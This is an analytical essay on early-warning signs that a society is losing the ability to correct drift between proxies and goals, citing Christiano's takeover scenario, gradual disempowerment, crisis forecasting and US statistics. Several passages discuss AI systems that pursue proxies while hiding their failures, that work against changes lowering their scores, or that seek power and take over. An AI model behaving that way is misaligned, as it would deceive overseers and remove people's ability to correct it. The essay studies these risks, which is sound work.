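# Leading indicators that a society is losing the ability to correct proxy drift

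## Proxy drift and how a society corrects it

A proxy is a measurable quantity that people use in place of a goal that is hard to measure. Schools use test scores to judge how well pupils are educated, and governments use gross domestic product to judge welfare. Proxy drift is the widening gap between a proxy and its goal as institutions pursue the proxy. Drift is common, and much of it does little lasting harm because somebody notices the gap and changes the measure. The harm lasts when a society can no longer do this. Five signs might give early warning that a society is losing this ability: less independent data, fewer people who can do the work that automated systems have taken over, reforms that fail, automated systems that are increasingly hard to stop using, and disputes about a metric in which only the metric's readings count as evidence.

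Drift can begin when someone who wants to be healthier buys a step counter and sets a daily target. Steps are much easier to measure than health, and at first the two rise together because a person who used to sit all day now walks. Some months later, the same person is walking on a sore knee, has given up swimming because the counter does not register it, and paces the kitchen at midnight instead of sleeping. The step count is higher than ever, but it is no longer a guide to the person's health.

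This is usually called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975. People mostly quote it as the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Goodhart himself made the narrower claim that a pattern in past statistics will "tend to collapse" when policymakers use it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms that go under the name, and the step counter can illustrate each.

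- **Regressional:** selecting for an imperfect proxy also selects for its errors. The office walker with the highest count is partly the one whose device overcounts.
- **Extremal:** a relationship that holds in the ordinary range breaks down outside it. What doctors know about people who walk 8,000 steps a day may not apply at 40,000.
- **Causal:** somebody acts on the proxy without touching the goal, for instance by shaking the counter.
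- **Adversarial:** other people, with aims of their own, exploit the proxy. An insurer offers a discount for steps, and customers strap the counter to the dog.

These call for different repairs. A better device helps with overcounting but not with the dog, so choosing a repair requires knowing why the proxy drifted.

*Against Proxy Optimization*, a forthcoming philosophy paper by Neth, uses a model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell to examine how badly the pursuit of a proxy can go. In the model, the state of the world is a list of *n* features. True value depends on all of them, but the proxy depends on only some, and limited resources force trade-offs. Maximizing the proxy then drives every feature it leaves out to its lowest possible level, because the resources that sustain those features could have gone into the proxy instead.

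Neth's worked example has two features, *x* and *y*, which can be thought of as walking and rest. Neither can fall below zero. True value is *x* + *y*, the resource limit is 2^*x* + 2^*y* ≤ 20, and the proxy is *x* alone. Someone who starts at (3, 3) has a true value of 6 and is below the resource limit, so they can at first walk more without resting less, and true value can climb to about 6.58. After that, every gain in *x* reduces *y*, until the process ends at about (4.25, 0), with a true value of 4.25. That is a small improvement for someone who starts at (2, 2), with a true value of 4. So pursuing a proxy can turn out better or worse than leaving things alone. It ends up worse when something the proxy omits is in decent shape today and matters so much that no gain in the proxy could make up for losing it. The result concerns the long run and doesn't show how quickly this happens.

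A society can correct proxy drift by changing the proxy as it fails. Doing this perfectly would require measuring every feature and its effect on true value, and as Neth points out, anyone who could do that would hardly need a proxy. In a more modest version, people need only a sense of whether things are getting better or worse. When things get worse, they stop optimizing the proxy, build a better one and start again. Neth finds this plausible for public policy, though institutions may have legal or other reasons to continue anyway. So even the modest version works only if people can tell that things are getting worse and are able to stop.

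### The argument that correction will fail

Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend), described how machine learning could remove both conditions. Part I of his forum post *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) compares two tasks. Someone who wants to persuade Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep whatever works. Trial and error doesn't work for helping Bob figure out whether he *should* vote for Alice, because no quick measurement shows whether the help was any good. The helper has to understand what they are doing and why it should turn out well.

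Christiano expects machine learning to widen the existing gap between goals that are easy to measure and goals that are not, because it works by trial and error on an enormous scale. Reducing reported crime will become easier more quickly than preventing crime, and raising reported life satisfaction will become easier more quickly than helping people live well. He expects institutions to use the new methods to pursue proxies, which will then diverge from what people wanted. In one of his examples, law enforcement initially drives down complaints but eventually suppresses them and hides its own failures.

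He expects people to respond while this happens. For a while they recognise the problems, improve the proxies and add ad hoc restrictions against manipulation. Then these fixes become too complex for human reasoning, so people rely on trial and error to find them. That also requires something easy to measure, so correction becomes another process that pursues a proxy. Eventually the combined effect of millions of systems, each optimising a simple target, works against large repairs. There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. Many people feel that something is off, but their efforts at reform are poorly directed. States that impose heavy restraints fall behind the others. Educated people continue to disagree in good faith, because for some time people really are getting richer.

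Patching can also make drift harder to see. In a comment under Christiano's post, Donald Hobson imagined a system that is meant to lower the crime rate and responds by lengthening the crime report form. People would quickly notice this and patch it, and the system would find a method that nobody notices only after many such rounds. Hobson was not very worried, because he thought a run of small failures would teach people how these systems fail, and that the remaining mismatch would be no worse than that of modern capitalism.

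Part I is a conditional scenario with no data or formal model behind it. It describes what happens if nobody solves the alignment problem. Christiano wrote in the comments that his median expectation was that people would solve it well enough to avoid catastrophe, and he conceded that the period in which people could still act might look brief to an onlooker.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *Gradual Disempowerment* without assuming that anyone chooses a bad proxy. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well today because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and because these systems need human labour and thought to run. Consumer spending makes up around 70% of US GDP, and around 60% of GDP goes to pay for labour. A state that depends on its workers' taxes has a reason to educate them,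 and its soldiers can refuse an order. If AI replaces the workers and the soldiers, the state loses that reason to educate people, and there are no soldiers to refuse its orders.

Using one institution to rescue another may only move the problem. If a state taxes AI profits and gives the money to its citizens, they come to depend on a state that no longer depends on them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this process could undermine the ordinary means of course correction and leave humanity unable to recover, even if each AI system follows the goal its owner gave it. If so, inspecting systems one at a time would not reveal the problem, and they propose, among other things, measuring human influence on whole sectors of society.

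The best historical support for the argument comes from rentier states, which are funded by oil or similar income and are less accountable to their citizens than states funded by taxes. These cases support the direction of the argument but provide little evidence about the end point, since every oil state so far has still needed human soldiers and officials.

### The objection that people would notice

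On the same forum, the user grue_slinky doubted that people would let things go so far, arguing that they try a new tool on everything and soon notice where it fails to solve the problem they actually have. *Critiquing "What failure looks like"* opens with the example of George Dantzig, the mathematician who invented the simplex algorithm for solving linear optimisation problems in the late 1940s. Dantzig used it to plan his diet and told his wife to serve whatever the computer chose. The first menu included 500 gallons of vinegar. He removed vinegar from the list of foods, and the next menu had 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more rounds he gave up and ate a common-sense diet. Plenty of machine learning was already in use at the end of the 2010s, and grue_slinky saw no sign of Part I unfolding.

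The Dantzig story carries some weight, but it is close to the easiest possible case. He could read the menu, he knew what food was, and he lost nothing by ignoring the machine. The missing evidence is harder to judge. Part I concerns a world in which AI runs most of the economy, and the systems of 2019 came nowhere near that. This answers the objection, but it also means that nobody can test the scenario directly until very late, which is a good reason to look for something that would change earlier.

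Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying "What failure looks like"*, was more sympathetic and still found a hole in the argument. Part I does not make clear why people could not take influence back before it was too late. Clarke proposed five mechanisms to fill the gap:

- Competition punishes whoever gives up the AI systems first.
- Those who profit from the systems capture the regulators.
- Honest ambiguity persists, because every clear metric is going up.
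- Society comes to depend on the systems and loses the skills to replace them.
- The systems themselves work against changes that would lower their scores.

Clarke argues that competition, capture and ambiguity mostly delay a repair, while dependence and resistance could make the loss permanent. Clarke supports this list with historical precedents, such as climate policy and the colonisation of New Zealand, but calls them far from decisive.

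A fair objection is that dependence alone does not make the damage permanent, because a society that cannot do without a system may still be able to repair it. YouTube's recommendation algorithm began by maximising clicks, and the company later changed it to learn from human feedback as well, without having to abolish the service. On this view, only an AI system that actively seeks power could make the damage permanent, and Christiano has since said that he too regards this as the main way the problem would become permanent. Carl Shulman, commenting under the original post, expected either that people would have fairly well-aligned AI and use it at once to undo things like click-driven manipulation, or that they would lose the power to undo them and go on to lose nearly everything.

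The disagreement is about whether people will keep the ability to correct proxy drift, since nobody in it denies that proxies drift. A society can have more or less of that ability well before any AI system seeks power.

### Four steps of correction

Correction means changing or dropping a proxy, or the system that pursues it, because the proxy no longer tracks its goal. Somebody has to notice the drift, diagnose its cause, decide on a repair and carry it out. A society's correction capacity is its ability to complete all four steps. Dantzig completed them when he noticed the vinegar in his diet, traced the problem to the list of foods, decided on a change that needed hardly anyone's agreement, and ate something else.

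An invented example helps show why public institutions have a harder time. A benefits agency uses an automated system to decide who is eligible for support. The ministry judges the system by the share of cases it closes within ten days, but the goal is for people who qualify to get the right amount of money promptly. In its first year the system clears a backlog, which improves both the share and progress toward the goal. Later the system begins to reject, on the ninth day, any claim with a missing document. The claimants apply again, and each new application counts as a new case. The share of cases closed in time keeps rising while more and more eligible people wait for months.

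Somebody has to *notice* this by looking at the claimants as well as the case files, for example through a survey of households that qualify. Somebody then has to *diagnose* the problem by tracing it to the missing-document rule, when the agency could just as well blame a wave of careless applicants. A caseworker who has decided claims by hand would probably spot the rule in an afternoon. The ministry has to accept that its preferred measure is misleading and *decide* what to replace it with. The agency then has to *carry out* the decision by altering or replacing the system, and find people to handle the claims in the meantime.

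Each of the five signs concerns one or two of these steps.

| Sign | Step | What goes wrong at the agency |
|---|---|---|
| Less independent data | Noticing | The household survey ends, and only the agency's own case records remain |
| Fewer people able to do the delegated work | Diagnosing | Claimants complain, but no one left can decide a claim by hand and see where the system errs |
| Metric-only disputes | Diagnosing and deciding | The ministry answers every complaint with the ten-day share |
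| Failed reforms | Deciding and carrying out | The ministry announces a repair, then drops it or never completes it |
| Rising exit cost | Carrying out | Everyone agrees that the system should go, and the agency cannot afford to switch it off |

The match is rough, because skilled caseworkers also help with noticing, and a high exit cost can discourage a minister from deciding anything. Of the four steps, diagnosis may be the most exposed to automation. In the talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano describes the most likely dangerous world as one in which very few people understand the domains that matter most. People in that world could see that claimants were going hungry without knowing what to change.

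A society that has stopped noticing drift will not diagnose it or attempt reforms, so it will record few failed reforms. A low reading on one warning sign can therefore mean that an earlier step in correcting drift has already broken down.

### Drift and lost capacity are different things

A society can have a lot of proxy drift and still be able to correct it well. CompStat, which US police departments use to track crime and police activity, is probably an example. Its figures affected officers' pay and promotion, and officers responded by underreporting crime. By Clarke's account, reported crime in New York fell 80% in one year, while officers in interviews put the real fall at about 40%. Clarke took these figures from a podcast, so they are only illustrative. If they are roughly right, the drift was large, but people still discovered it because those who had tampered with the numbers worked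 in an institution that outsiders could understand and question.

A society can also lose the ability to correct drift before any drift occurs, and this is easier to miss. Suppose the benefits agency's system works well this year, and the ten-day share is a decent guide to whether people get their money. But the agency has let its last caseworkers go, the household survey has lost its funding, and the contract makes leaving ruinously expensive. A change in the benefit rules next year could make the share a poor guide, and the agency would then have no good way to find out or fix the problem. A warning would be most useful at this stage, before claimants have suffered and while the minister's figures all look fine.

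Counting known cases of proxy drift cannot distinguish a society with little drift from one that fails to detect it, because the count depends on both the amount of drift and the number of people looking for it. A run of scandals about bad metrics may show that auditors and journalists are doing their work, and a decade with few reported cases may mean that the metrics were good or that nobody checked.

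## What makes a sign a leading indicator

Economists sort statistics by when they move relative to a recession. Building permits usually fall before one starts (a leading indicator), industrial output falls while it lasts (coincident), and the average length of unemployment keeps rising after it ends (lagging). At the benefits agency, the departure of experienced caseworkers could be a leading indicator, the number of eligible households still waiting for money could be a coincident one, and the compensation a court awards those households years later could be a lagging one.

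A statistic that moves before an outcome must meet four other conditions to be useful as a warning. The outcome has to be defined clearly enough that others can check whether it happened. A mechanism has to link the statistic to the outcome, or the match may be luck. The warning has to leave enough lead time, which is the interval between the warning and the point after which correction is no longer feasible. False alarms, which are warnings that the outcome does not follow, have to be rare enough that people keep listening. *How Reliable Are Recession Prediction Models?*, an article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, lists more basic requirements for recession indicators, including reliable data collection, smooth changes from month to month and reasonably prompt publication.

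### A defined outcome and a mechanism

Currency crises are a good model because economists have tried hard to predict them and have recorded how well their predictions did. In a crisis, a country's currency drops sharply, or its central bank uses up much of its foreign reserves to prop the currency up. *Leading Indicators of Currency Crises* (Reinhart, Kaminsky and Lizondo, 1998) proposed a system that monitors several economic indicators and treats an extreme reading as a signal that a crisis may come within 24 months. It counts a crisis when a weighted average of the monthly falls in the currency and in reserves is more than three standard deviations above its mean. The cut-off is arbitrary, but anyone with the data can apply it. *Do Indicators of Financial Crises Work?* (Edison, 2000) rebuilt the system with a cut-off of 2.5 standard deviations and found 70 crises in the same 20 countries,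 compared with 72 in the original.

The choice of definition and sample can still affect the conclusion. By Edison's account, Eichengreen, Rose and Wyplosz studied industrial countries, included interest rates in their definition, and concluded that attacks on a currency come without clear early warnings. Frankel and Rose studied 105 developing countries, looked only at large exchange-rate movements, and concluded that their model would give a warning.

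There is no agreed definition of when a society has lost its correction capacity. Richard Ngo, commenting under Christiano's post, complained that its second part, in which AI systems seek influence and eventually fail together, does not distinguish shocks that people could recover from from those they could not. Another commenter, Zvi, thought that civilisation had already lost most of its ability to achieve anything it cannot measure quickly. If he is right, the five signs are lagging indicators. It is hard to show that he is wrong without defining the outcome.

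An indicator can also be circular if it is part of the loss it is supposed to predict. A shortage of people who can diagnose faults has this problem, because correction capacity includes the ability to diagnose faults. One way to avoid the problem is to name a later event for the indicator to predict. For the benefits agency, the event might be that eligible people still cannot get their money on time two years after the ministry decided to fix the system. An outsider could check whether that happened, and the agency could lose its caseworkers, its household survey and its right to leave the contract cheaply well before then.

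A mechanism matters because anyone who searches enough statistics will find some that happened to move before past crises. Berg and Pattillo (1999), in *Are Currency Crises Predictable?*, consider this danger acute when there are few crises and many candidate variables. Reinhart and colleagues chose their 15 candidates partly on theoretical grounds. An overvalued currency, for example, makes a country's exports expensive, and investors may start to bet that the currency will fall. Still, when Berg and Pattillo re-estimated the system on 23 countries, only 8 of the 15 indicators were informative. Share prices and bank deposits gave signals more often in quiet times than before crises. Each of the five signs of failing correction also has a plausible mechanism, which makes it worth testing but does not show that it works.

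### Signals and noise

Reinhart and colleagues set each signal's threshold relative to a country's own history. If the threshold for credit growth is the 80th percentile, the indicator gives a signal in the 20% of months when that country's credit grew fastest. Each month then falls into one of four groups, depending on whether there was a signal and whether a crisis followed within 24 months.

Berg and Pattillo tested how well the system would have predicted the 1997 Asian crisis if it had been built using only earlier data. They combined the indicators into one estimated probability of crisis and counted an alarm whenever that probability exceeded 25%. The table gives their results in monthly observations.

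| | Crisis within 24 months | No crisis within 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | A = 31 | B = 52 |
| No alarm | C = 91 | D = 286 |

The noise-to-signal ratio is the share of quiet months that had a false alarm, divided by the share of pre-crisis months that had a correct one:

[B / (B + D)] / [A / (A + C)]

A perfect indicator scores 0 on this ratio, and one that gives signals equally often before crises and in quiet times scores 1, which makes it useless. Reinhart and colleagues set each threshold where the ratio was lowest. In Berg and Pattillo's estimates on data up to April 1995, the best single indicator was the real exchange rate (the exchange rate adjusted for prices) compared with its trend, at 0.25. The combined alarm in the table did much worse on new data, going off in 15% of quiet months and 25% of pre-crisis months, a ratio of about 0.61.

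Of the 83 alarms, 52 were false, and the system missed 91 of the 122 pre-crisis months. It still did better than guessing, since a crisis followed 37% of the alarms and 24% of the months without an alarm. It also had some success in ranking countries by how badly the 1997 crisis would hit them. Two rival models that Berg and Pattillo tested gave no useful forecasts.

A low noise-to-signal ratio can be misleading when an indicator rarely gives a signal. When Berg and Pattillo raised the alarm threshold to a probability of 50%, only six alarms remained, and five were correct. The ratio fell to about 0.07, but 117 of the 122 pre-crisis months passed without a warning. Similarly, when Edison compared single indicators, the real exchange rate ranked first by noise-to-signal ratio but fifteenth by the share of crises it signaled at least once in advance.

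Where to put the threshold depends on how much worse a missed crisis is than a false alarm. *Evaluating EWIs*, a Bank for International Settlements note on early warning indicators, acknowledges that nobody knows how policymakers weigh the two, and instead uses the lowest noise-to-signal ratio. That seems the wrong choice for a loss that may be permanent. Missing it would do far more harm than an unnecessary inspection, so a noisier sign that misses few cases would be better.

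The Asian economies showed clear signs of distress as early as 18 months before their currencies collapsed. Kaminsky (2000), in *Currency and Banking Crises*, used this to defend the approach against the view that nobody could have foreseen the crisis, but expected the exact timing of crises to remain "an elusive goal". Berg and Pattillo's poor scores are compatible with this if the indicators measure how fragile an economy is and something else determines when a crisis begins. Edison recommends using such a system alongside ordinary monitoring to choose which countries to examine more closely. Signs that a society is losing the ability to correct proxy drift would probably be most useful in the same way.

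Publishing a warning can make an indicator look less accurate than it is. If a government or its lenders respond to the warning and prevent the crisis, statisticians have to count it as a false alarm. Berg and Pattillo add that a warning system that works at first may stop working once people know about it and change their behaviour. Goodhart's law also applies to warning signs. An agency under pressure to show that it still has skilled caseworkers could keep ten on the payroll without giving them any cases.

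### Why most alarms can be false

Even if a sign is good, most of its alarms will be false when the outcome is rare. Suppose a country has 100 policy areas and is losing its correction capacity in 5 of them. A sign that catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 20% of the rest will flag 4 failing areas and 19 healthy ones, so only 4 of its 23 alarms, or 17%, are true.

This sign has a noise-to-signal ratio of 0.20/0.80 = 0.25, the same as Berg and Pattillo's best currency indicator. The currency indicator looked more reliable because crises were more common in the data. In Edison's replication, a crisis followed 59% of the real exchange rate's signals. If the country were losing correction capacity in 25 of its 100 policy areas, the same sign would flag 20 of those and 15 of the others. 57% of its alarms would then be correct.

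The odds that an alarm is true equal the odds of the outcome before the alarm, divided by the noise-to-signal ratio. If 5 areas in 100 are failing, the starting odds are 5 to 95, and a ratio of 0.25 makes the odds that an alarm is true 4 to 19. The ratio would have to be below about 0.05 for more than half of the alarms to be true. A sign that flags 80% of failing areas could then wrongly flag only about 4% of healthy ones.

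An alarm that is 17% likely to be true is still informative, because the chance of trouble in a flagged area is more than three times the average, while in the 77 areas without an alarm it is about 1%. This would justify sending auditors to all 23 flagged areas, but not scrapping the automated system in each of them, because 19 areas would lose a system that was doing no harm. Several signs together could predict trouble more accurately, provided that they do not all go wrong for the same reasons.

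The rates in this example are invented, and nobody has real ones. Economists could estimate how often their indicators failed because they had about 70 currency crises to study. No comparable list exists of policy areas that lost the ability to correct proxy drift, or of similar areas that kept it.

### Slow recovery from small shocks

Some researchers look for a warning that would appear in many different systems before an abrupt change, whatever its cause. Such a warning would be valuable where there are few past cases to learn from. The main candidate is *critical slowing down*, in which a system recovers more slowly from small shocks as it nears a tipping point.

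Shallow lakes are a well-studied example of tipping. A lake can stay clear for years while fertiliser runs into it, because water plants hold the sediment in place and keep the water clear enough for them to grow. Past a certain level of fertiliser, the plants die off and the water turns cloudy. Reducing the fertiliser to just below that level does not bring them back, since they cannot grow in cloudy water. Ecologists often picture the state of such a system as a ball in a valley. As the lake approaches the tipping point, the valley gets shallower, so the ball rolls back more slowly after a push, and a smaller push can send it over the edge.

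The simplest mathematical version has two parts. Let *x* be the system's distance from its normal state. Without new shocks, *x* shrinks at a recovery rate λ, so that a disturbance of size *x*₀ has shrunk to *x*₀ exp(−λ*t*) after time *t*. Meanwhile random shocks of strength σ (the noise) keep pushing the system away again. If λ and σ stay constant, two results follow:

- The variance of *x* is σ²/2λ.
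- The correlation between two readings a time Δ*t* apart is exp(−λΔ*t*).

Suppose the recovery rate λ falls from 1.0 to 0.2 per year. The time the system takes to recover halfway from a shock rises from about eight months to three and a half years. The correlation between readings a year apart rises from 0.37 to 0.82, because much of last year's disturbance is still there. The variance grows fivefold, because new shocks arrive before the old ones have faded. An observer can see the rises in correlation and variance in ordinary data without knowing what is weakening the system.

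Other causes can produce the same changes. If σ becomes about 2.2 times as large and λ stays the same, the variance also grows fivefold, although the system is no closer to tipping. The correlation stays at 0.37, so a rise in both is better evidence than a rise in variance alone. The warning can also fail to appear, because one extreme event or a sudden lasting change in conditions can tip a system that had been recovering quickly.

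For proxy drift, *x* could be the gap between a proxy and its goal, and λ would reflect how quickly people close that gap after something widens it. Slower repair of known faults would then be a direct measurement of a falling recovery rate.

### Eight centuries of felled trees

Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2021), in *Loss of resilience preceded transformations of pre-Hispanic Pueblo societies*, looked for slowing down in the farming societies of the US Southwest between about 500 and 1300. Tree rings in the timbers of old buildings show the year each tree was felled, which gives a yearly record of construction. Building came in long bursts. Between bursts, communities broke up, and people settled in new places and adopted new styles of architecture and pottery. The study covers five of these transitions.

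For the period before each transition, the researchers removed the long-term trend from the number of trees felled each year and calculated the correlation between one year's deviation and the next in a moving window. The correlation rose before all but one of the transitions, and so did the variance. Using 1,000 random series with the same frequency structure as the real data, they estimated a probability of 0.0038 that chance would produce such a set of rising correlations. Bad weather alone does not explain the transitions, since conditions for growing maize were poor at some point in every period, often without a collapse.

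Scheffer and colleagues admit that the number of felled trees is a very indirect measure of people's confidence in their society. They argue only that insecurity and unrest would affect building in some way. They also considered whether the correlation could have risen because people had fallen into repeating what they did the year before. They found little support for this, partly because it would probably not have raised the variance.

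The exception was the final transition, in the late 1200s, which ended with the whole remaining farming population leaving the Four Corners region. A battle at Castle Rock Pueblo killed at least 40 residents, according to *Consequences of climate-driven relocation in the Prehispanic US Southwest*. The correlation and variance moved erratically before this transition, so the method gave no clear warning of the most dramatic of the five. The period may have been too short and the data too noisy, or this collapse may have been a different kind of event, caused by a severe climate downturn.

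In the Pueblo study, the slowing down is a warning that people are getting ready to abandon the existing order. According to Scheffer and colleagues, three things can hold such an order in place: an elite that benefits from it, reluctance to give up what people have invested in, and pressure to agree with the majority. The same things can stop people from correcting a bad proxy. A society stuck with one could therefore look very resilient, because every attempt at reform fades within months and the old routine returns. A measure of recovery has to be based on the goal, which at the benefits agency means how soon eligible people get their money after a disruption. Measuring how soon the agency returns to its usual rate of closing cases could give the opposite result.

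### Choosing cases after the event

All five Pueblo periods are in the study because archaeologists already knew that they had ended. In 2012, Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings explained why choosing cases this way is a problem. They simulated systems that were not approaching a tipping point and selected the runs that collapsed by chance. In those runs, the usual warning statistics gave false positives more often than they should. A chance collapse tends to follow a series of shocks in the same direction, which looks like slow recovery in the data.

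Boettiger and Hastings call this mistake the prosecutor's fallacy, which is confusing the probability of the evidence if the defendant is innocent with the probability that the defendant is innocent given the evidence. A study of past collapses can show how often a warning came before a collapse, but a forecaster needs to know how often a collapse follows a warning, and that also requires cases in which nothing collapsed. The 1,000 random series in the Pueblo study do not solve this problem, because they show that the trends are unusual in random data as a whole, but not how unusual they are in random data that happens to end in a collapse.

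The objection applies to much of the other evidence. *Slowing down as an early warning signal for abrupt climate change* (Dakos, Scheffer and colleagues, 2008) found rising correlation before each of eight abrupt shifts in the Earth's past climate, but the researchers already knew that all eight had happened. The objection applies less to the currency studies because they include quiet months. But these studies usually cover only countries that have had at least one crisis. Edison notes that this could bias the results, though probably only a little in a large and varied sample.

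Experiments avoid the problem because researchers choose the case before they know how it will turn out. In *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011), ecologists gradually added top predators to a lake over three years to destabilise its food web, and monitored a neighbouring lake for comparison. Warning signals appeared in the first lake more than a year before its food web had finished changing. This is good evidence that slowing down is real and can appear early. But two lakes are too few to estimate a false alarm rate, and researchers can't run such an experiment on a country.

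### How much time a warning would leave

A warning can be accurate and still come too late. Reinhart, Goldstein and Kaminsky (2000), in *Some Policy Issues Regarding an Early Warning System*, note that their ranking of currency indicators gave equal credit to a signal 12 months before a crisis and a signal one month before. They therefore separately tabulated the average time between each indicator's first signal and the crisis. Some repairs also take longer than others. A central bank can raise interest rates in a day, but the benefits agency could take years to train new caseworkers.

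Carl Shulman predicted that people will either undo the damage at once or lose nearly everything, which would leave little time for a warning in between. He called the intermediate states unstable, partly because people with fairly well-aligned AI would also use it to make better-aligned AI. He could imagine one lasting mixture, with AI systems having taken over some countries while people remain in charge of others.

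Christiano conceded that the time to act might look brief, because he expected AI capable of catastrophe to arrive only shortly before technology accelerated enormously. He thought an outright takeover might follow roughly a year after things had gone wrong, depending on how early that happened. If there is a Dyson sphere (a structure that captures a star's energy) in 2050, he wrote, it is not clear that anyone will care what happened in 2048 and 2049. He also thought that everything might still look fine on video when it had already gone wrong, so that a person would need to grasp facts beyond human comprehension to see the problem. These are two people's judgements about a situation that has never occurred, but both expected the time to be short despite disagreeing about much else.

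If the period lasts about a year, yearly statistics are nearly useless within it. The survey for one year may appear halfway through the next, and a single bad reading proves little. One popular rule for predicting recessions requires an index of leading indicators to fall for two months in a row, and a stricter rule requires three to avoid false signals. Applying the stricter rule to a yearly statistic would take three years, plus the delay in publication. The latest figures also tend to be the least clear. *Measuring Current Economic Fluctuations* (Shiskin, 1973) examined 18 major economic indicators and found more noise relative to signal in current readings than in historical ones.

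Critical slowing down would take even longer to detect. In the earlier example, the correlation between yearly readings rose by 0.45, from 0.37 to 0.82. With ten readings before the change and ten after it, the usual approximation gives a margin of error of roughly 0.7 on that increase. Bringing the margin below 0.45 would take about 25 yearly readings on each side, or half a century in all. Monthly readings would not provide twelve times as much information, because ten years contain the same few shocks and recoveries however often someone measures them.

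Yearly statistics can therefore help only if they track something that declines slowly before the brief period begins. A plausible example is the number of people who can decide a benefits claim by hand, which might fall over a decade, while the agency could still reverse course. A low number would indicate that the agency is poorly prepared to handle a fault, but not when the fault will come.

Shulman's argument raises a further problem that faster statistics would not solve. In his account, the outcome depends on whether people have fairly well-aligned AI, so the same worrying figures could come before a quick recovery or a near-total loss. An alarm would be false in the first case and probably too late in the second. A commenter called SoerenMind found a gap in this account. AI that is only somewhat aligned may aim at the wrong thing when people ask it to help with alignment, and the most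 plausible way for it to help is to produce solutions that people can check. SoerenMind did not apply the point to warning signs, but checking presumably requires both people who understand the work and data that did not come from the AI. If so, skills and independent data would affect which outcome follows, and they would be worth measuring even if the intermediate period is short.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, doubts that events would follow a steady trend. He criticises gradual scenarios, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues, because all the feedback in them makes matters worse and society slides toward catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He expects people to organise for and against AI as it spreads, so a trend could reverse or break abruptly. Ten years of steady decline in an indicator would then be a poor guide to the eleventh. A warning might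 also provoke the opposition that prevents the outcome, and would then look like another false alarm.

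## Shrinking independent data

The benefits agency's share of claims decided within ten days can rise because the service is improving or because the agency is rejecting more claims on the ninth day. To tell which, someone has to compare the share with an independent measure of the goal, meaning one produced by people who gain nothing from the proxy's value and do not use its data. A university's survey of households that qualify for support would be independent, but a satisfaction score that the agency calculates from its own case files would not.

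Some simple algebra explains why independence matters. Put the proxy and the goal on the same scale, and let *G* be the true level of the goal, *D* the drift and *e* the ordinary error in the independent measure:

- The proxy is *P* = *G* + *D*.
- The independent measure is *M* = *G* + *e*.
- The gap between them is *P* − *M* = *D* − *e*.

The goal, *G*, drops out of the gap between the proxy and *M*, so people can see drift without observing the goal directly. A constant error in *M* does not affect how the gap changes over time. But if *M* uses some of the proxy's data, and so includes a fraction *a* of its drift, *D*, the gap becomes (1 − *a*)*D* − *e*, where *e* is *M*'s own error. If *a* is 1, the two measures differ only by *e*, however far both have moved from the goal.

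Volkswagen's diesel cars passed the US laboratory test for nitrogen oxides because software in the engine recognised the test and turned the emission controls up. Repeating the test would not have exposed this. In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University fitted cars with portable equipment and drove them on ordinary roads. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit and another 5 to 20 times. A BMW mostly stayed within the limit, which made faulty equipment an unlikely explanation. After the results came out in May 2014, Volkswagen blamed technical problems and unusual driving conditions for more than a year. It admitted to the software in September 2015, after California's regulator had run its own tests and the federal regulator had threatened not to approve the next year's models. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

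Luis Martínez applied the same idea to governments in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (2022). A government benefits from reporting high growth, but it cannot easily change how bright its cities look from a satellite. Light is a crude measure of output, so a gap between light and reported GDP in a single country proves little. Martínez compared groups of countries and found that the same increase in light accompanied a larger increase in reported GDP in autocracies than in democracies. He estimated that autocracies overstate their yearly growth by about 35%, which would turn real growth of 2% into a reported 2.7%.

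Martínez found that differences in economic structure, urbanisation and electrification did not account for the result. The excess also appeared only in the parts of GDP that depend on government information and that outsiders can't easily check. This fits manipulation better than it fits a difference in how autocracies use electric light.

A society shows this warning sign when fewer of the proxies it relies on have an independent measure to compare them with, or when the existing measures become less independent.

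### Response rates and staffing in the United States

The United States is a useful test because its statistical agencies publish figures on their own condition. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) bases its monthly jobs report on a survey of households, which gives the unemployment rate, and a survey of employers, which gives the number of jobs. Response to both fell steeply between 2015 and 2025, according to *Federal Statistics* (2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress. *2026 Midyear Update* (Pierson, Bowen and colleagues, 2026), a review for the American Statistical Association, reports a further fall in response to the household survey and staff losses at all 13 of the main federal statistical agencies. Response to the Consumer Expenditure Survey, which records what households buy, has been even worse, according to *Bad government statistics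 can cost the economy billions*, an Economist article reprinted in the Hindustan Times.

| | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Response, household survey | 87% (2015) | 64% (November 2025) |
| Response, employer survey | 62% (2015) | 42% (2025) |
| Response, Consumer Expenditure Survey | nearly 70% (about ten years ago) | 40% |
| Response, farmers' planting survey | 44% (2025) | 38% (2026) |
| Staff, BLS | 2,321 (2024) | 1,846 (July 2026) |
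| Staff, Census Bureau | 13,232 (2024) | 10,683 (July 2026) |
| Staff, education statistics agency | about 100 (2024) | 12 (July 2026) |

The 64% partly reflects unusual events. The Atlanta Fed's *More Than Missing Data* (2026) shows that response to the household survey had been falling by more than 2 percentage points a year since the pandemic, then fell by almost 5 points between September and November 2025. There was a federal shutdown in between, and the Census Bureau, which runs the survey for BLS, may have sent fewer of the letters that normally tell households to expect the survey.

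The longer-term decline in survey responses may have nothing to do with the government's conduct. Brookings' *Why did people stop responding to federal economic surveys* lists the difficulty of reaching people, the time a survey takes and privacy concerns, and notes that surveys outside government face the same problems.

If BLS approaches the same number of households, a fall in the response rate from 87% to 69% widens the margin of error by only about 12%. The greater worry is bias, because people who don't answer may differ from those who do. The bias equals the share of people who don't answer multiplied by the difference between the two groups. Suppose unemployment is 4% among those who answer and 5% among those who don't. The survey then understates unemployment by 0.13 percentage points when 13% of households don't answer, and by 0.31 points when 31% don't.

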